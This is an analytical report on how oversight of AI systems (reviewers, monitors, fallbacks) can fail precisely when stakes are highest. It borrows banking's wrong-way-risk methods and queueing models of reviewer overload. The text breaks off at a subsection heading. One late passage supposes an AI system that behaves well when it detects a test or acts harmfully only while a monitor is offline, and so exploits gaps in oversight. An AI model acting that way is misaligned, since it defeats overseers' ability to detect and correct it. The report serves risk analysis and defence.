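# Modelling AI oversight failures that coincide with the highest stakes

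## Why average failure rates can understate the risk

Organisations that use AI systems usually add oversight layers, which are checks meant to catch or contain the systems' errors. The common kinds are human reviewers, automated monitors and fallback systems. A human reviewer approves, corrects or refuses what the system proposes. An automated monitor, often a second AI model, scans the system's outputs or actions and blocks or flags the suspicious ones. A fallback system takes over once something has gone wrong, for example by stopping a vehicle or returning a trading desk to manual control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems because technical safeguards cannot eliminate every risk.

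Every oversight layer lets some errors through. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful errors it fails to stop, and the joint miss rate of several layers is the share that all of them fail to stop. Published rates are mostly averages over whatever mix of conditions the testers sampled. Because some errors do more damage than others, an average understates the risk, possibly by a lot, if a layer fails mostly when an error would be disastrous, and overstates it if the layer fails mostly when little is at stake.

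A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is the usual place to argue that the layers are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the standard definition in British defence, a safety case argues that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", which includes unfavourable conditions. A single percentage can easily hide poor performance in those conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a rail system that detects a person on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. Across the expected environment, the system misses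 at most one person in a million, but it could miss a far higher proportion in thick fog if thick fog is rare.

### What a stack of layers is worth

Since no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers use several. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment*, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." When a new model that works for long stretches on its own caused incidents inside the company, OpenAI paused its internal use and rebuilt the safeguards on the same principle, called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards" and compares it to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none works every time.

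That description depends heavily on the layers being independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and then shows that if the layers fail independently, the chance of an attack getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25%, or one attack in 400. Safety cases for frontier AI seldom include this calculation, since most of them argue in words, but a reader who accepts that three decent layers make a very safe system has implicitly made a similar one.

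*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a stack of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance is 0.1. The nine extra techniques then add no protection, and the stack is ten times as likely to fail as the single technique. Where a real stack falls between these extremes depends on how far its techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

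Dung and Mai made a rough assessment of seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven general failure modes, such as a sudden jump in capability or a system that only pretends to share human goals. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into present training methods, but they share five of the seven failure modes. One failure mode, dangerous generalisation from training to new situations, threatens six of the seven techniques. However, debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, have nearly complementary weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique with unusual failure modes can deserve more research effort than a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as the others.

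The argument is sound, but the ratings are much less certain. Dung and Mai call them exploratory, and a grid of ticks and crosses does not measure correlation. They also warn in the text that iterated amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, may be prone to deception and collusion, yet they mark it as free of both in the grid. They deliberately set aside monitoring and other controls around a finished system, so the grid does not rate human reviewers, monitors or fallbacks. Direct measurements of correlated misses do exist for automated checks, including those in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026).

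### Adding the stakes

Even a correctly measured joint miss rate leaves out how much damage the misses cause. As Feakins and colleagues note, safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and severity varies between situations.

Let H be the harm at stake: the harm to expect in a given situation if there were no oversight, which is the chance of an AI error times the damage it would do. Let F be the miss rate in that same situation, for one layer or for the whole stack. The expected harm with oversight in place is then the average of H times F over all situations, written E[HF]. The tempting shortcut is to take the average of H and the average of F and multiply those. The exact relation is

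E[HF] = E[H]E[F] + Cov(H,F)

Expected harm equals the average harm at stake, E[H], times the average miss rate, E[F], plus the covariance of H and F, which is the average of (H − E[H])(F − E[F]). The covariance is positive if oversight tends to miss more when more is at stake, negative if it tends to miss less, and zero if the miss rate has no linear relation to the stakes. This identity follows from multiplying out the definition of covariance, so it requires no assumption about AI.

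A small example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the correction. The crisis state is the set of conditions in which the harm at stake is far above normal. An analyst should define it in advance by observable signs, such as a declared emergency or market volatility above a stated level, so that nobody can choose afterwards which days count. In this example, the crisis state holds 1% of the time. The harm at stake is 1 unit normally and 100 units in a crisis. Oversight misses 5% of harmful errors normally and 50% in a crisis (its stressed miss rate).

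The average harm at stake is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, and the average miss rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50% = 5.45%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.108. The true expected harm from misses is 0.99 × 1 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 100 × 0.5, or about 0.55. The difference of 0.44 is the covariance between harm and miss rate. Dividing the true figure by the product of the averages gives the dependence multiplier, which is about 5 here.

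Most of the gap comes from weighting miss rates by time instead of by the harm at stake. The crisis state takes up 1% of the time, so a time average gives its miss rate a weight of 1%. But that state accounts for 1 of the 1.99 units of average harm at stake, so its miss rate should have a weight of about one half when estimating expected harm. The overall miss rate is 27.6% when weighted by harm, compared with 5.45% when weighted by time.

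Dependence can also reduce the risk. Suppose everyone pays closer attention in an emergency, so the stressed miss rate is 1%. Multiplying the averages then gives 0.099, but the true figure is 0.06, so the multiplier falls to about 0.6. Banks face the same problem with borrowers and trading partners, and call the harmful pattern wrong-way risk and the helpful one right-way risk.

| Miss rate in a crisis | Average miss rate | Product of averages | True expected harm | Dependence multiplier |
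|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.96% | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 5.00% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 5.15% | 0.102 | 0.250 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5.45% | 0.108 | 0.550 | 5.1 |

From the top row to the bottom row, expected harm rises about ninefold, while the average miss rate rises by half a percentage point. A team that tracks only the average would probably dismiss that small increase as noise. Its test data would not help much either, because about ten of 1,000 errors sampled evenly over time would come from the crisis state.

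*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates expected loss as the probability that the AI system fails, times the probability that a failure gets past the controls and does harm, times the average severity of that harm. The formula is correct if that average covers only the harms that get through. The paper's example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and an average loss of $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures take effect and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human reviewers who catch 85% of failures, it drops to $225,000. Both calculations use the same $50,000 average, which assumes that reviewers are as good at catching expensive failures as cheap ones.

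Reviewers may miss expensive failures more often than cheap ones. Suppose that 27 of the 30 monthly failures would cost $10,000 each and the other three $410,000 each, which still averages $50,000. Reviewers who miss 10% of the cheap failures and 60% of the expensive ones miss 15% overall, as in the example, but the expected loss is $765,000. The average failure rate could equally overstate the risk, since the lender in the example sends only approvals above $10,000 to a human, and reviewers may well take most care over the largest loans. Srivastava and Sah list the relation between severity and automation among their open questions.

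*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later framework by one of the two, addresses this point explicitly. It makes each factor conditional on the ones before it and requires evidence before an assessor can assume that controls are independent. It also separates expected loss from stressed loss, the loss under a stated severe scenario. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the framework leads to better decisions.

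### Three questions that people often merge

People who worry about oversight "failing in a crisis" may mean that the layers of oversight fail together, that the AI system makes more errors, or that oversight gets weaker. Each possibility affects a different part of the calculation.

Whether layers fail together affects the joint miss rate. If two monitors miss the same 5% of errors whatever the stakes, their joint miss rate is 5%, twenty times the 0.25% they would have if they failed independently. Multiplying the measured 5% by the average harm at stake still gives the correct expected harm, because the miss rate doesn't change with the stakes.

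Suppose two layers each miss 5% normally and 50% in a crisis, and fail independently of each other within each state. Their joint miss rate averages 0.50%, while multiplying their separate averages gives 0.30%. That difference, a factor of 1.7, may seem tolerable. But with the harm figures from the earlier example, true expected harm is 0.25, about 43 times the 0.006 obtained by multiplying the two average miss rates by the average harm. The averages also exaggerate the second layer's contribution. They imply that adding it cuts expected harm eighteenfold, but the actual reduction is a little more than half. A low correlation between layers, measured over ordinary conditions, is therefore no evidence of how they perform together when the stakes are high.

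If AI errors are more common in crises, more harm is at stake in them. This raises the risk, but it does not by itself make it wrong to multiply the average miss rate by the average harm at stake. If oversight misses 5% of errors in every state, the covariance between the miss rate and the harm at stake is zero, and expected harm is 1.99 × 5%, where 1.99 is the average harm at stake. The analyst only has to include crises in that average.

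In practice, logs record misses per error, not per hour. Suppose the harm at stake rises hundredfold in the crisis state because errors are ten times as frequent and each is ten times as damaging. The crisis state then produces about 9% of all errors, and a complete log would show a miss rate of 9.1%, compared with the time average of 5.45%. Multiplying 9.1% by the average harm at stake, 1.99, gives 0.18. This is closer to the true figure than the 0.108 obtained from the time average, but it is still only about a third of the true figure.

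High error rates and weak oversight can also share a cause. Srivastava and Sah discuss Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after it installed faulty software. They concede that the firm's heavy automation may have discouraged testing before release. If so, the automation made a failure more likely to happen and also more likely to run unchecked.

The sign of the correction in the two-state example depends on whether oversight is weaker in crises, which is an empirical question. Reviewers in an emergency may have more cases and less time for each, or their employer may call in senior staff and suspend automated actions. A monitor may receive inputs unlike its training data, or the errors may be so obvious that it catches nearly all of them. Two layers of the same system could differ in this respect. The general literature offers little guidance. *Keeping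 an Eye on AI* describes the conditions for effective human oversight as "yet to be understood", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for frontier AI nascent compared with that in other safety-critical sectors. Until someone measures a layer's stressed miss rate, an average of about 5% is compatible with a multiplier of either 5 or 0.6.

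## How banks measure and limit wrong-way risk

Banks have long had to estimate multipliers like these, because a trading partner may fail just when it owes them most. Counterparty credit risk is the risk that the other side of a contract, the counterparty, defaults before it has paid everything it owes. A bank knows roughly how much is outstanding on an ordinary loan, but the amount owed on a derivative, a contract whose value follows some market price, changes daily and can change direction. If an interest rate contract is worth $8 million to the bank when the counterparty fails, the bank can lose up to $8 million. If the contract is worth $8 million to the counterparty, the bank still owes that money and loses nothing through the default. The bank's exposure is the amount it could lose if the counterparty failed at a given moment, so it is never below zero.

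The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the counterparty fails within a stated period, usually a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank does not get back. Expected loss is PD × EAD × LGD, where EAD is the exposure at the time of default. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, gives this formula in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005).

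Dealers build a similar product into their prices. Hull and White (2012), in *CVA and Wrong-Way Risk*, define the credit value adjustment, or CVA, as the amount a dealer takes off the value of its derivatives with a counterparty because that counterparty might default. If exposure and default are independent, the dealer can divide the life of the contracts into short periods and add up

CVA = LGD × Σ EE(t) × PD(t)

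Here EE(t) is the average exposure in period t, in today's money, and PD(t) is the chance that the counterparty defaults in that period. Suppose there is only one period, the exposure is equally likely to be $2 million or $18 million, the PD is 2% and the LGD is 60%. The average exposure is $10 million, so the CVA is $120,000.

If exposure and default are not independent, the dealer needs E[exposure | default], the average exposure in cases where the counterparty defaults, which may be far from the average over all cases. For a single period, the correct figure is LGD × PD × E[exposure | default]. Dividing this by the figure that assumes independence gives E[exposure | default] / E[exposure], the credit version of the dependence multiplier.

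### General and specific wrong-way risk

The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) defines two kinds of wrong-way risk. The risk is general when counterparties' default probabilities rise with general market risk factors, and specific when the nature of a bank's trades with one counterparty links that counterparty's default to the bank's exposure to it.

As an example of general wrong-way risk, suppose a bank in a country with a fragile currency promises to sell dollars to a foreign bank in a year, at a price fixed today in the local currency. If the currency collapses, the promise becomes very valuable to the foreign bank, but the collapse also damages the local economy and makes the local bank more likely to fail. The contract is ordinary, and the foreign bank's contracts with other local firms probably have the same weakness. An exporter that earns dollars could keep the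 same promise more easily, so the direction of the risk depends on who makes the promise as well as on the trade.

The standard example of specific wrong-way risk, also used in the Basel Committee's *Internal models method for counterparty credit risk*, is a company that sells put options on its own shares. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the company's shares fall to almost nothing, the option is worth almost $100, but the buyer has to collect the money from a company that is failing. By contrast, an option to buy the company's shares at a fixed price is worth most when the company is doing well.

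Banks manage general wrong-way risk by monitoring exposures by industry, region and product and by running stress tests. If a trade has specific wrong-way risk and the counterparty is legally connected to the company whose shares or bonds underlie it, the Basel Committee requires the bank to remove the trade from the group of trades whose gains and losses it offsets against each other, rather than rely on an estimated correlation. The bank must then value an equity derivative, for instance, as if the underlying security had already defaulted.

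The size of the effect varies a lot between trades. Using prices from December 2008, Ben-Abdallah, Breton and Marzouk found that CVA on interest rate swaps more than doubled for many counterparties once they allowed for the correlation between default risk and the level of interest rates (reported by Risk.net in *CVA study highlights scale and causes of wrong-way risk*). The same correlation produced wrong-way risk on interest rate floors, which pay out when rates are low, and right-way risk on caps, which pay out when rates are high. December 2008 was near the worst of the financial crisis, so the doubling may not be typical of calmer years.

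### Letting the default rate depend on exposure

Hull and White proposed a simple way of putting this dependence into the simulations that dealers already run. Their model makes the default rate a function of a variable in the simulation, such as the value of the dealer's contracts with the counterparty:

h = exp(a + bw)

The hazard rate h is the rate at which the counterparty defaults at a given moment if it has survived until then. The variable w is the value of the contracts to the dealer. The parameter b sets the strength and direction of the dependence. A positive b means wrong-way risk, a negative b means right-way risk, and b = 0 means neither. The exponential keeps the default rate above zero. The parameter a sets the general level of the default rate and can differ from date to date.

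The dealer simulates thousands of possible paths for interest rates, currencies and other market variables, and works out w and then h at each date on each path. It then adjusts a until the average survival probability over all the paths matches the one implied by market prices, such as the price of insurance against the counterparty's default. Finally, it calculates the losses.

Adjusting a matters because the market price already fixes the counterparty's average default rate. In the earlier example, if b is 0.1 per million dollars, the default rate at an exposure of $18 million is about five times the rate at $2 million. To keep the average at 2%, the rates must be about 3.33% and 0.67%. The CVA then rises from $120,000 to about $184,000, a multiplier of 1.5. If b is −0.1, the two rates swap, the CVA is about $56,000 and the multiplier is a little under 0.5.

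Suppose the dealer had instead fixed *a* so that the default rate at zero exposure was 2%. The rates would be 2.4% and 12.1%, averaging 7.3%, and the CVA would be about $668,000. Most of that increase would come from assuming more defaults than the market price implies, and only a factor of 1.5 from their timing.

Fixing the average also caps the multiplier. If every default happened when the exposure was $18 million, the CVA would be $216,000, and no value of b can raise it above that. *Wrong Way Risk in Measuring Counterparty Risk* (2015) gives a method for computing the range from independence to the worst case.

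The multiplier equals 1 plus the product of three factors: the correlation between exposure and default rate, the standard deviation of exposure divided by its mean, and the standard deviation of the default rate divided by its mean. In the example, that is 1 + 1 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 1.5. A high correlation therefore raises the multiplier only slightly if either the exposure or the default rate hardly varies. In *CVA wrong way risk multiplier decomposition and efficient CVA curve*, Pang, Chen and Li (2015) break down the ratio of wrong-way to independent CVA in terms of the same kinds of quantity.

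A positive b does not guarantee a multiplier above 1 once there are many periods. Ghamami and Goldberg (2014), in *Stochastic Intensity Models of Wrong Way Risk*, show that in a class of models that includes Hull and White's, wrong-way CVA need not exceed independent CVA. They trace this to general properties of how modellers fit the default rate to market prices. For example, on a path where exposure is high for years, the counterparty has probably defaulted early, so it is less likely to default later, when the exposure may be greatest. They point out that the capital charges for CVA under Basel III, the rules that followed the financial crisis, are based on the assumption that wrong-way risk raises CVA.

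The hardest part in practice is choosing b. An analyst can estimate it from the past relation between a counterparty's credit and the value of the trades, but that history may contain no crisis. The alternative is to rely on judgement. More elaborate models don't remove the difficulty. Brigo and Vrins (2016), in *Disentangling wrong-way risk*, write that finding a sound and tractable method is still a challenge, because the theoretically consistent models need heavy computation and are hard to use. *Model independent WWR for regulatory CVA* (2020) more directly splits CVA into an independent part and a wrong-way part, the second of which depends on correlations that a bank can estimate from market, simulated or historical data. This makes the assumptions easier to see, but the estimates are only as good as the data.

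### The default rate in a bad year

Hull and White's model concerns one counterparty. A bank also has to know how many of its borrowers could fail in the same year, and for that the Basel Committee uses a one-factor Gaussian model. It gives the default probability in a bad state of the world as

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ · z) / √(1 − ρ) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- PD is the borrower's average probability of default over good and bad years.
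- Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It converts a number into the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below that number.
- Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which converts a probability back into a number. For a PD of 1% it gives −2.33.
- z is the state of the shared factor, which stands for the whole economy. A larger z is a worse state, 0 is a middling one, and a value of 3.09 or more comes up one year in a thousand.
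- ρ is the asset correlation, between 0 and 1. It measures how strongly each borrower's fortunes depend on the shared factor.

The formula comes from a model in which a firm defaults if its assets end the year worth less than it has to pay. The change in asset value is the sum of two normal variables: the shared factor, with weight √ρ, and the firm's own luck, with weight √(1 − ρ). The firm defaults if this sum falls below Φ⁻¹(PD), the threshold that makes the average default probability equal PD. When the shared factor is in state z, it lowers every firm's assets by √ρ · z, so each firm needs less bad luck of its own to default. Only that luck is still uncertain, so the formula divides by its weight, √(1 − ρ).

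The table applies the formula to borrowers who all have an average PD of 1%. The Committee uses a correlation of 4% for credit cards and similar revolving consumer debt, and between 12% and 24% for large companies, with the higher figures for the safest firms.

| Asset correlation | Default rate in a middling year | One-in-100 bad year | One-in-1,000 bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.88% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
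| 12% | 0.66% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| 24% | 0.38% | 8.7% | 17.6% |

All three groups have the same average default rate, but the most correlated group does best in an ordinary year and by far the worst in a terrible one. A bank with records from only a few ordinary years could easily conclude that the most correlated group was the safest.

The Committee sets capital for the one-in-1,000 year. Its correlation formula assigns a large company with a 1% PD a correlation of about 19%, which gives a default rate of 14% in that year. The bank must multiply this rate by a loss given default (LGD) that also reflects a bad year, because the collateral behind the loans may have fallen in value too. If the LGD is 40% on average and 60% in a downturn, expected loss in the bad year is 14% × 60%, or 8.4% of the exposure, compared with 0.4% if both averages are used. The Committee considered a formula for converting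 average LGDs into downturn LGDs, as it has for PDs, but decided that banks' methods were still changing too much and left the more advanced banks to make their own estimates.

The Committee chose this model partly for convenience. It wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, not on the rest of the portfolio, and essentially only models with a single shared factor have that property. It says the choice does not mean it prefers this model to others. It also set a high confidence level partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. The model assumes a normal distribution, and a distribution with fatter tails would generally put more simultaneous defaults in the worst years. The approach is still used in Canada, where the bank supervisor's capital rules (OSFI, 2026) combine PD, LGD and exposure at default through risk-weight functions.

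### The alpha multiplier

Banks that use their own models to calculate derivative exposures have a cruder safeguard, a multiplier called alpha. The Basel Committee requires these banks to calculate their average exposure over the coming year, adjusted so that the expected exposure doesn't decline as trades expire. They then multiply this average, called the effective expected positive exposure, by alpha. The default alpha is 1.4, so an average of $10 million counts as $14 million. A bank may estimate its own alpha with the supervisor's approval, but it can't go below 1.2. These figures come from the version of the rule that took effect in January 2023, and they still applied in August 2026.

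Alpha is a ratio of two amounts of economic capital, which is the capital a bank calculates it needs to survive extreme losses. The bank calculates the numerator by simulating market prices and defaults together across all its counterparties, so that exposures can be high when defaults are common. It calculates the denominator by treating each counterparty's average exposure as if it were a fixed loan. If the numerator is $140 million and the denominator is $100 million, alpha is 1.4.

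Alpha therefore differs from the dependence multiplier of section 1, which compares average losses. Wrong-way risk can affect the two differently. Skoglund shows in *Credit valuation adjustment tail risk and the impact of wrong way trades* that it can affect extreme CVA losses more than CVA itself. Alpha also depends on features that have little to do with wrong-way risk, such as whether a portfolio has a few very large counterparties. Supervisors may require a higher alpha for such a portfolio, or for one with particularly high exposure to general wrong-way risk. The Committee warns supervisors that banks' own estimates of alpha can vary significantly because of mistakes in the underlying models.

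The same rule also requires a bank to calculate its capital requirement with both current and stressed market data, and to use the larger result for the whole portfolio. The bank cannot reduce this requirement by counting contract clauses that oblige a counterparty to hand over collateral when its credit quality deteriorates. A counterparty in trouble may be unable to comply, so this protection could easily fail when the bank needs it.

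### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was an investment firm that used borrowed money to take very large positions in the shares of a few companies. It defaulted in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. The Basel Committee's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) repeatedly cite Archegos as an example of what exposure models can miss.

The banks had protected themselves with two kinds of collateral. A client pays variation margin as prices move, to cover what it currently owes. Initial margin is meant to cover losses that arise after the client's last payment and before the bank finishes closing out the client's positions, which means selling or hedging them. To estimate how much they could still lose, banks calculate potential future exposure. They simulate many scenarios and take a high percentile of the resulting exposures, often the 95th or 99th.

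For Archegos, this forecast was less than a tenth of the losses banks made in closing out its positions. Archegos failed to pay one dealer more than $1 billion in variation margin, although the dealer's model had projected no shortfall. The closeout did not take unusually long, so slow selling does not explain the gap.

Archegos held technology shares that moved together, and they fell suddenly. Its banks demanded a huge variation margin payment. Because Archegos had borrowed so heavily, the fall that created the demand also left it unable to pay, and it defaulted. The banks then had to compete with one another to sell large holdings of the same few shares, which pushed prices down further.

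The models described a different kind of event. A typical model assumes that the client pays its variation margin in full until it defaults, and that the default is unrelated to the price of its shares. The bank can then lose money only through ordinary price movements during the closeout, and the initial margin covers nearly all of those. These assumptions nearly guarantee a forecast of zero.

Suppose a bank finances $100 million of shares for a client and holds $15 million of initial margin, enough to cover 99% of the price falls that could happen during a closeout, so its model forecasts no loss at the 99th percentile. If the shares suddenly fall by 40% and the client can't pay, the bank is $25 million short. When a client with heavy debts and few holdings defaults, a fall of that size is common because it is the most likely cause of the default. But the model treats such a fall as extremely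 unlikely in the days after a default.

The Basel Committee concludes that the models also severely underestimated how much concentration and the difficulty of finding buyers would add to the cost of selling positions. It does not name the dealers or describe their individual models, and one default is not enough evidence to determine which alternative model is best. Alpha is not applied to potential future exposure, so the two are not directly comparable, but adding 40% would have done little to correct a forecast that was too low by a factor of ten and would not have changed a forecast of zero.

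### What the Basel Committee now asks of banks

The guidelines cover everything from checks on new clients to computer systems. Four of the requests deal directly with the problem that Archegos exposed:

- A bank should have a dedicated framework for finding, measuring, reporting and limiting wrong-way risk, both general and specific, and it should go beyond what regulation strictly requires. The bank should also consider treating the risk as specific if a counterparty depends heavily on the asset behind the trade, even without a legal connection.
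- Its stress tests should apply market shocks to the trades and the collateral together. A test that shocks the trades but leaves the collateral at full value assumes away the wrong-way risk in the collateral.
- It should test situations in which its protections fail. A court might refuse to enforce a contract, positions that usually offset each other might stop doing so, or the bank might be unable to collect the collateral or sell it.
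- It should monitor simple measures that need no model. These include the total value of a client's positions without subtracting hedges, the kinds of asset that make up the collateral, and the total exposure to each country.

Gross position size is the simplest of these measures and in some ways the most robust. It ignores probability and makes a well-hedged client look riskier than it is, but no assumption about margin payments could have reduced the gross size of Archegos's positions to zero. The Committee presents such measures as an addition to models. It also wants banks to check whether their models would have produced realistic figures for known disasters such as Archegos and Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998.

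Measurement is useful only if it leads to limits on exposure. The limit for a counterparty should reflect its credit quality, how much the bank can find out about it, and how quickly the bank could unwind its positions. When price moves alone push an exposure over its limit, the Committee calls it a passive breach and wants the bank to review it as seriously as any other. Banks also need a plan for cutting exposures even when markets are volatile and buyers are few. The best-run banks rehearse with mock closeouts involving traders, lawyers, risk managers and operations staff, and choose a different type of counterparty each year.

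All of this is guidance that supplements the binding standards, and the Basel Committee expects small banks with simple exposures to do less. Some of the wording has become firmer. In 2024, the Committee described applying shocks to trades and collateral together as something that banks with sound practices do, but in the consolidated version of January 2026 it says that banks should do it. Neither version includes figures on how much the recommended practices reduce losses, so the case for them rests on the failures supervisors saw and the reasoning behind the remedies.

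### From credit to AI oversight

An oversight layer resembles a counterparty because an organisation relies on it for protection that it may fail to provide. Most terms used in credit risk therefore have an equivalent in AI oversight.

| Credit term | Counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Counterparty | An oversight layer |
| Default | The layer fails to stop a harmful error |
| Exposure | Harm at stake |
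| Probability of default (PD) | Average miss rate |
| Default probability in a bad state | Stressed miss rate |
| Loss given default (LGD) | Share of the damage that nobody can reverse after a miss |
| CVA under independence | Average harm at stake times average miss rate |
| Wrong-way CVA divided by independent CVA | Dependence multiplier |
| State of the shared factor (z) | Severity of a condition that affects many cases or layers, such as a surge in workload |
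| Asset correlation (ρ) | How strongly misses depend on that condition |
| General wrong-way risk | A disaster makes errors more damaging and also overloads the reviewers |
| Specific wrong-way risk | A monitor runs on the same model as the system it checks |
| Collateral | A further layer, such as a fallback system |
| Closeout period | Time from the last effective check until people regain control |
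| Alpha | An add-on for dependence, with no standard value for oversight |

Exposure and harm at stake are not exact equivalents, because exposure is an amount of money, whereas harm at stake already includes the probability of an AI error. The calculations in section 1 also assume that a missed error does its full damage, which amounts to an LGD of 100%. If staff can reverse part of the damage, the calculation should include that, but only once. The Basel Committee forbids banks from using the same collateral to reduce both exposure and LGD, and an analyst could make the same mistake by counting a fallback system both as a layer and as a reason to expect less damage.

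One of the analogy's more serious weaknesses is that oversight failure has no market price. Hull and White can adjust the parameter *a* because traders price the counterparty's default. Nobody trades contracts on whether a reviewer will miss an error, so an analyst who raises the miss rate for crises has no outside figure for working out how far to lower it elsewhere.

Banks often work without such a price, though, and use their own estimates of PDs in the one-factor formula. An organisation can similarly estimate an average miss rate by planting known errors and counting how many get through, then use that average to set the model's overall level. This estimate is a weaker basis for calibration than a market price, because it depends on which errors the testers plant and under what conditions, and nobody loses money if it is out of date.

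Having too few events to estimate correlations from is a harder problem. The Committee based its corporate correlations on years of supervisors' records of companies in the G10 group of large economies, but a newly deployed AI system may never have been through a crisis. The 12% to 24% range describes companies' dependence on the economy, so it gives no basis for setting correlations for reviewers or monitors.

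Even banks have few examples of the worst events. The Basel Committee accepts invented scenarios where the historical data contain no severe crisis, and its model-free measures need no crisis data. A bank can't make a client default to see what happens, but an organisation that oversees AI can overload its reviewers for an afternoon, plant errors in their queue and count the misses. The result will probably be too favourable if the reviewers know it is an exercise, but it is still a direct measurement of something that banks can usually only infer.

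Banks can also hold capital against losses that their models miss, but money set aside does much less for someone harmed by a medical error or a failed power grid. Limiting exposure to such harms matters more than having a buffer, so the useful parts of the banking rules are position limits and exit plans.

The most fundamental difference from banking is that an AI system may respond to the people and monitors overseeing it. The shared factor in the one-factor model is the state of the economy, which does not adapt to exploit weaknesses in a bank's risk model. A capable AI system might behave well when it detects a test, or wait until a monitor is offline before acting harmfully. Suppose oversight is down 5% of the time and works perfectly otherwise. Errors that occur at random then go undetected 5% of the time. If the system acts harmfully only when oversight is down, all its harmful actions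 go undetected, a miss rate twenty times as high. No parameter estimated from random errors would predict that increase.

A bank's client can hide its debts. It can also build up the same position at several dealers so that none of them sees the total, which the Basel Committee calls horizontal hoarding. The Committee says banks should demand more information from riskier clients, verify it where practicable, and set tighter limits for clients that won't provide it or refuse their business. This approach only partly carries over to AI systems, because a client has a legal identity and a reputation to lose, and usually can't study the bank's model while it trades. An analyst should give little weight to a fitted correlation when an AI system may be looking for gaps in oversight. Limits on what the system can do, such as a maximum payment size, are safer if the system cannot change them, because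 they do not depend on predicting its behaviour.

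## Estimating how human review changes in a crisis

The calculations in section 1 need a stressed miss rate for every oversight layer, including the human reviewers. In an emergency, reviewers have more cases (load), less time for each one (time pressure) and more fear or exhaustion (stress), and their mistakes do more harm (stakes). Higher stakes could make them more careful, while the other three changes would probably make them less accurate. Researchers have mostly studied these influences one at a time and outside real emergencies, so an analyst has to combine results from separate studies to estimate the miss rate.

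### Load

Suppose one reviewer clears 10 cases an hour on average and must clear each case within an hour of its arrival. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, review times vary according to an exponential distribution, and the reviewer takes cases in order. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear μ, the long-run share of cases that take longer than t hours, including the wait, is

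e^(−(μ − λ)t)

For μ = 10 and t = 1, this gives the following results.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to clear a case | Share of cases late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 61% |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 an hour increases the workload by 19% but more than quadruples the share of late cases. The delay depends on spare capacity, μ − λ, which falls from 2 cases an hour to 0.5. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue never reaches a stable average length. If 15 cases arrive each hour for four hours, the backlog grows by about 20, and the last case waits about two hours.

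A late review lets an error through only if the AI system's action goes ahead without approval. Suppose actions go ahead after an hour, late cases stay in the queue, and the reviewer misses 5% of the errors in cases reviewed on time. The miss rate is then about 18% at 8 arrivals an hour and 63% at 9.5, although the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. If actions wait for approval instead, unreviewed errors stay blocked, but correct actions are delayed too, which may be just as harmful in an emergency.

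Reviewers can also keep up by spending less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models supervisory load as the number of outputs times the reviewer time each needs. If 15 cases arrive each hour and each needs six minutes, a reviewer has 90 minutes of work for every 60 minutes available, and must skip some cases or review them all less thoroughly. The model is theoretical and uncalibrated, but Naito cites evidence from patent offices. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

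Under the same model, records of caught errors can be misleading. Suppose reviewers see 100 cases a day, 10 of which contain errors, and catch eight of the errors. In a crisis, they see 200 cases a day, 20 of which contain errors, and catch 40% of the errors, which is again eight. The log records eight catches on both days, but misses rise from two to 12.

Studies of hospitals that COVID-19 overloaded could support the claim that overload is dangerous without supplying a miss rate for human review. A researcher could compare death rates in the same hospital in crowded and quiet weeks, adjusting for patients' age and illness. But crowded hospitals may also admit sicker patients, run short of equipment and move staff to unfamiliar wards, and treatment changed between waves. Even a careful comparison would measure the effect of crowding on care as a whole, and only some of any extra deaths would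 come from errors that a second person should have caught.

### Sending more cases to a tired reviewer

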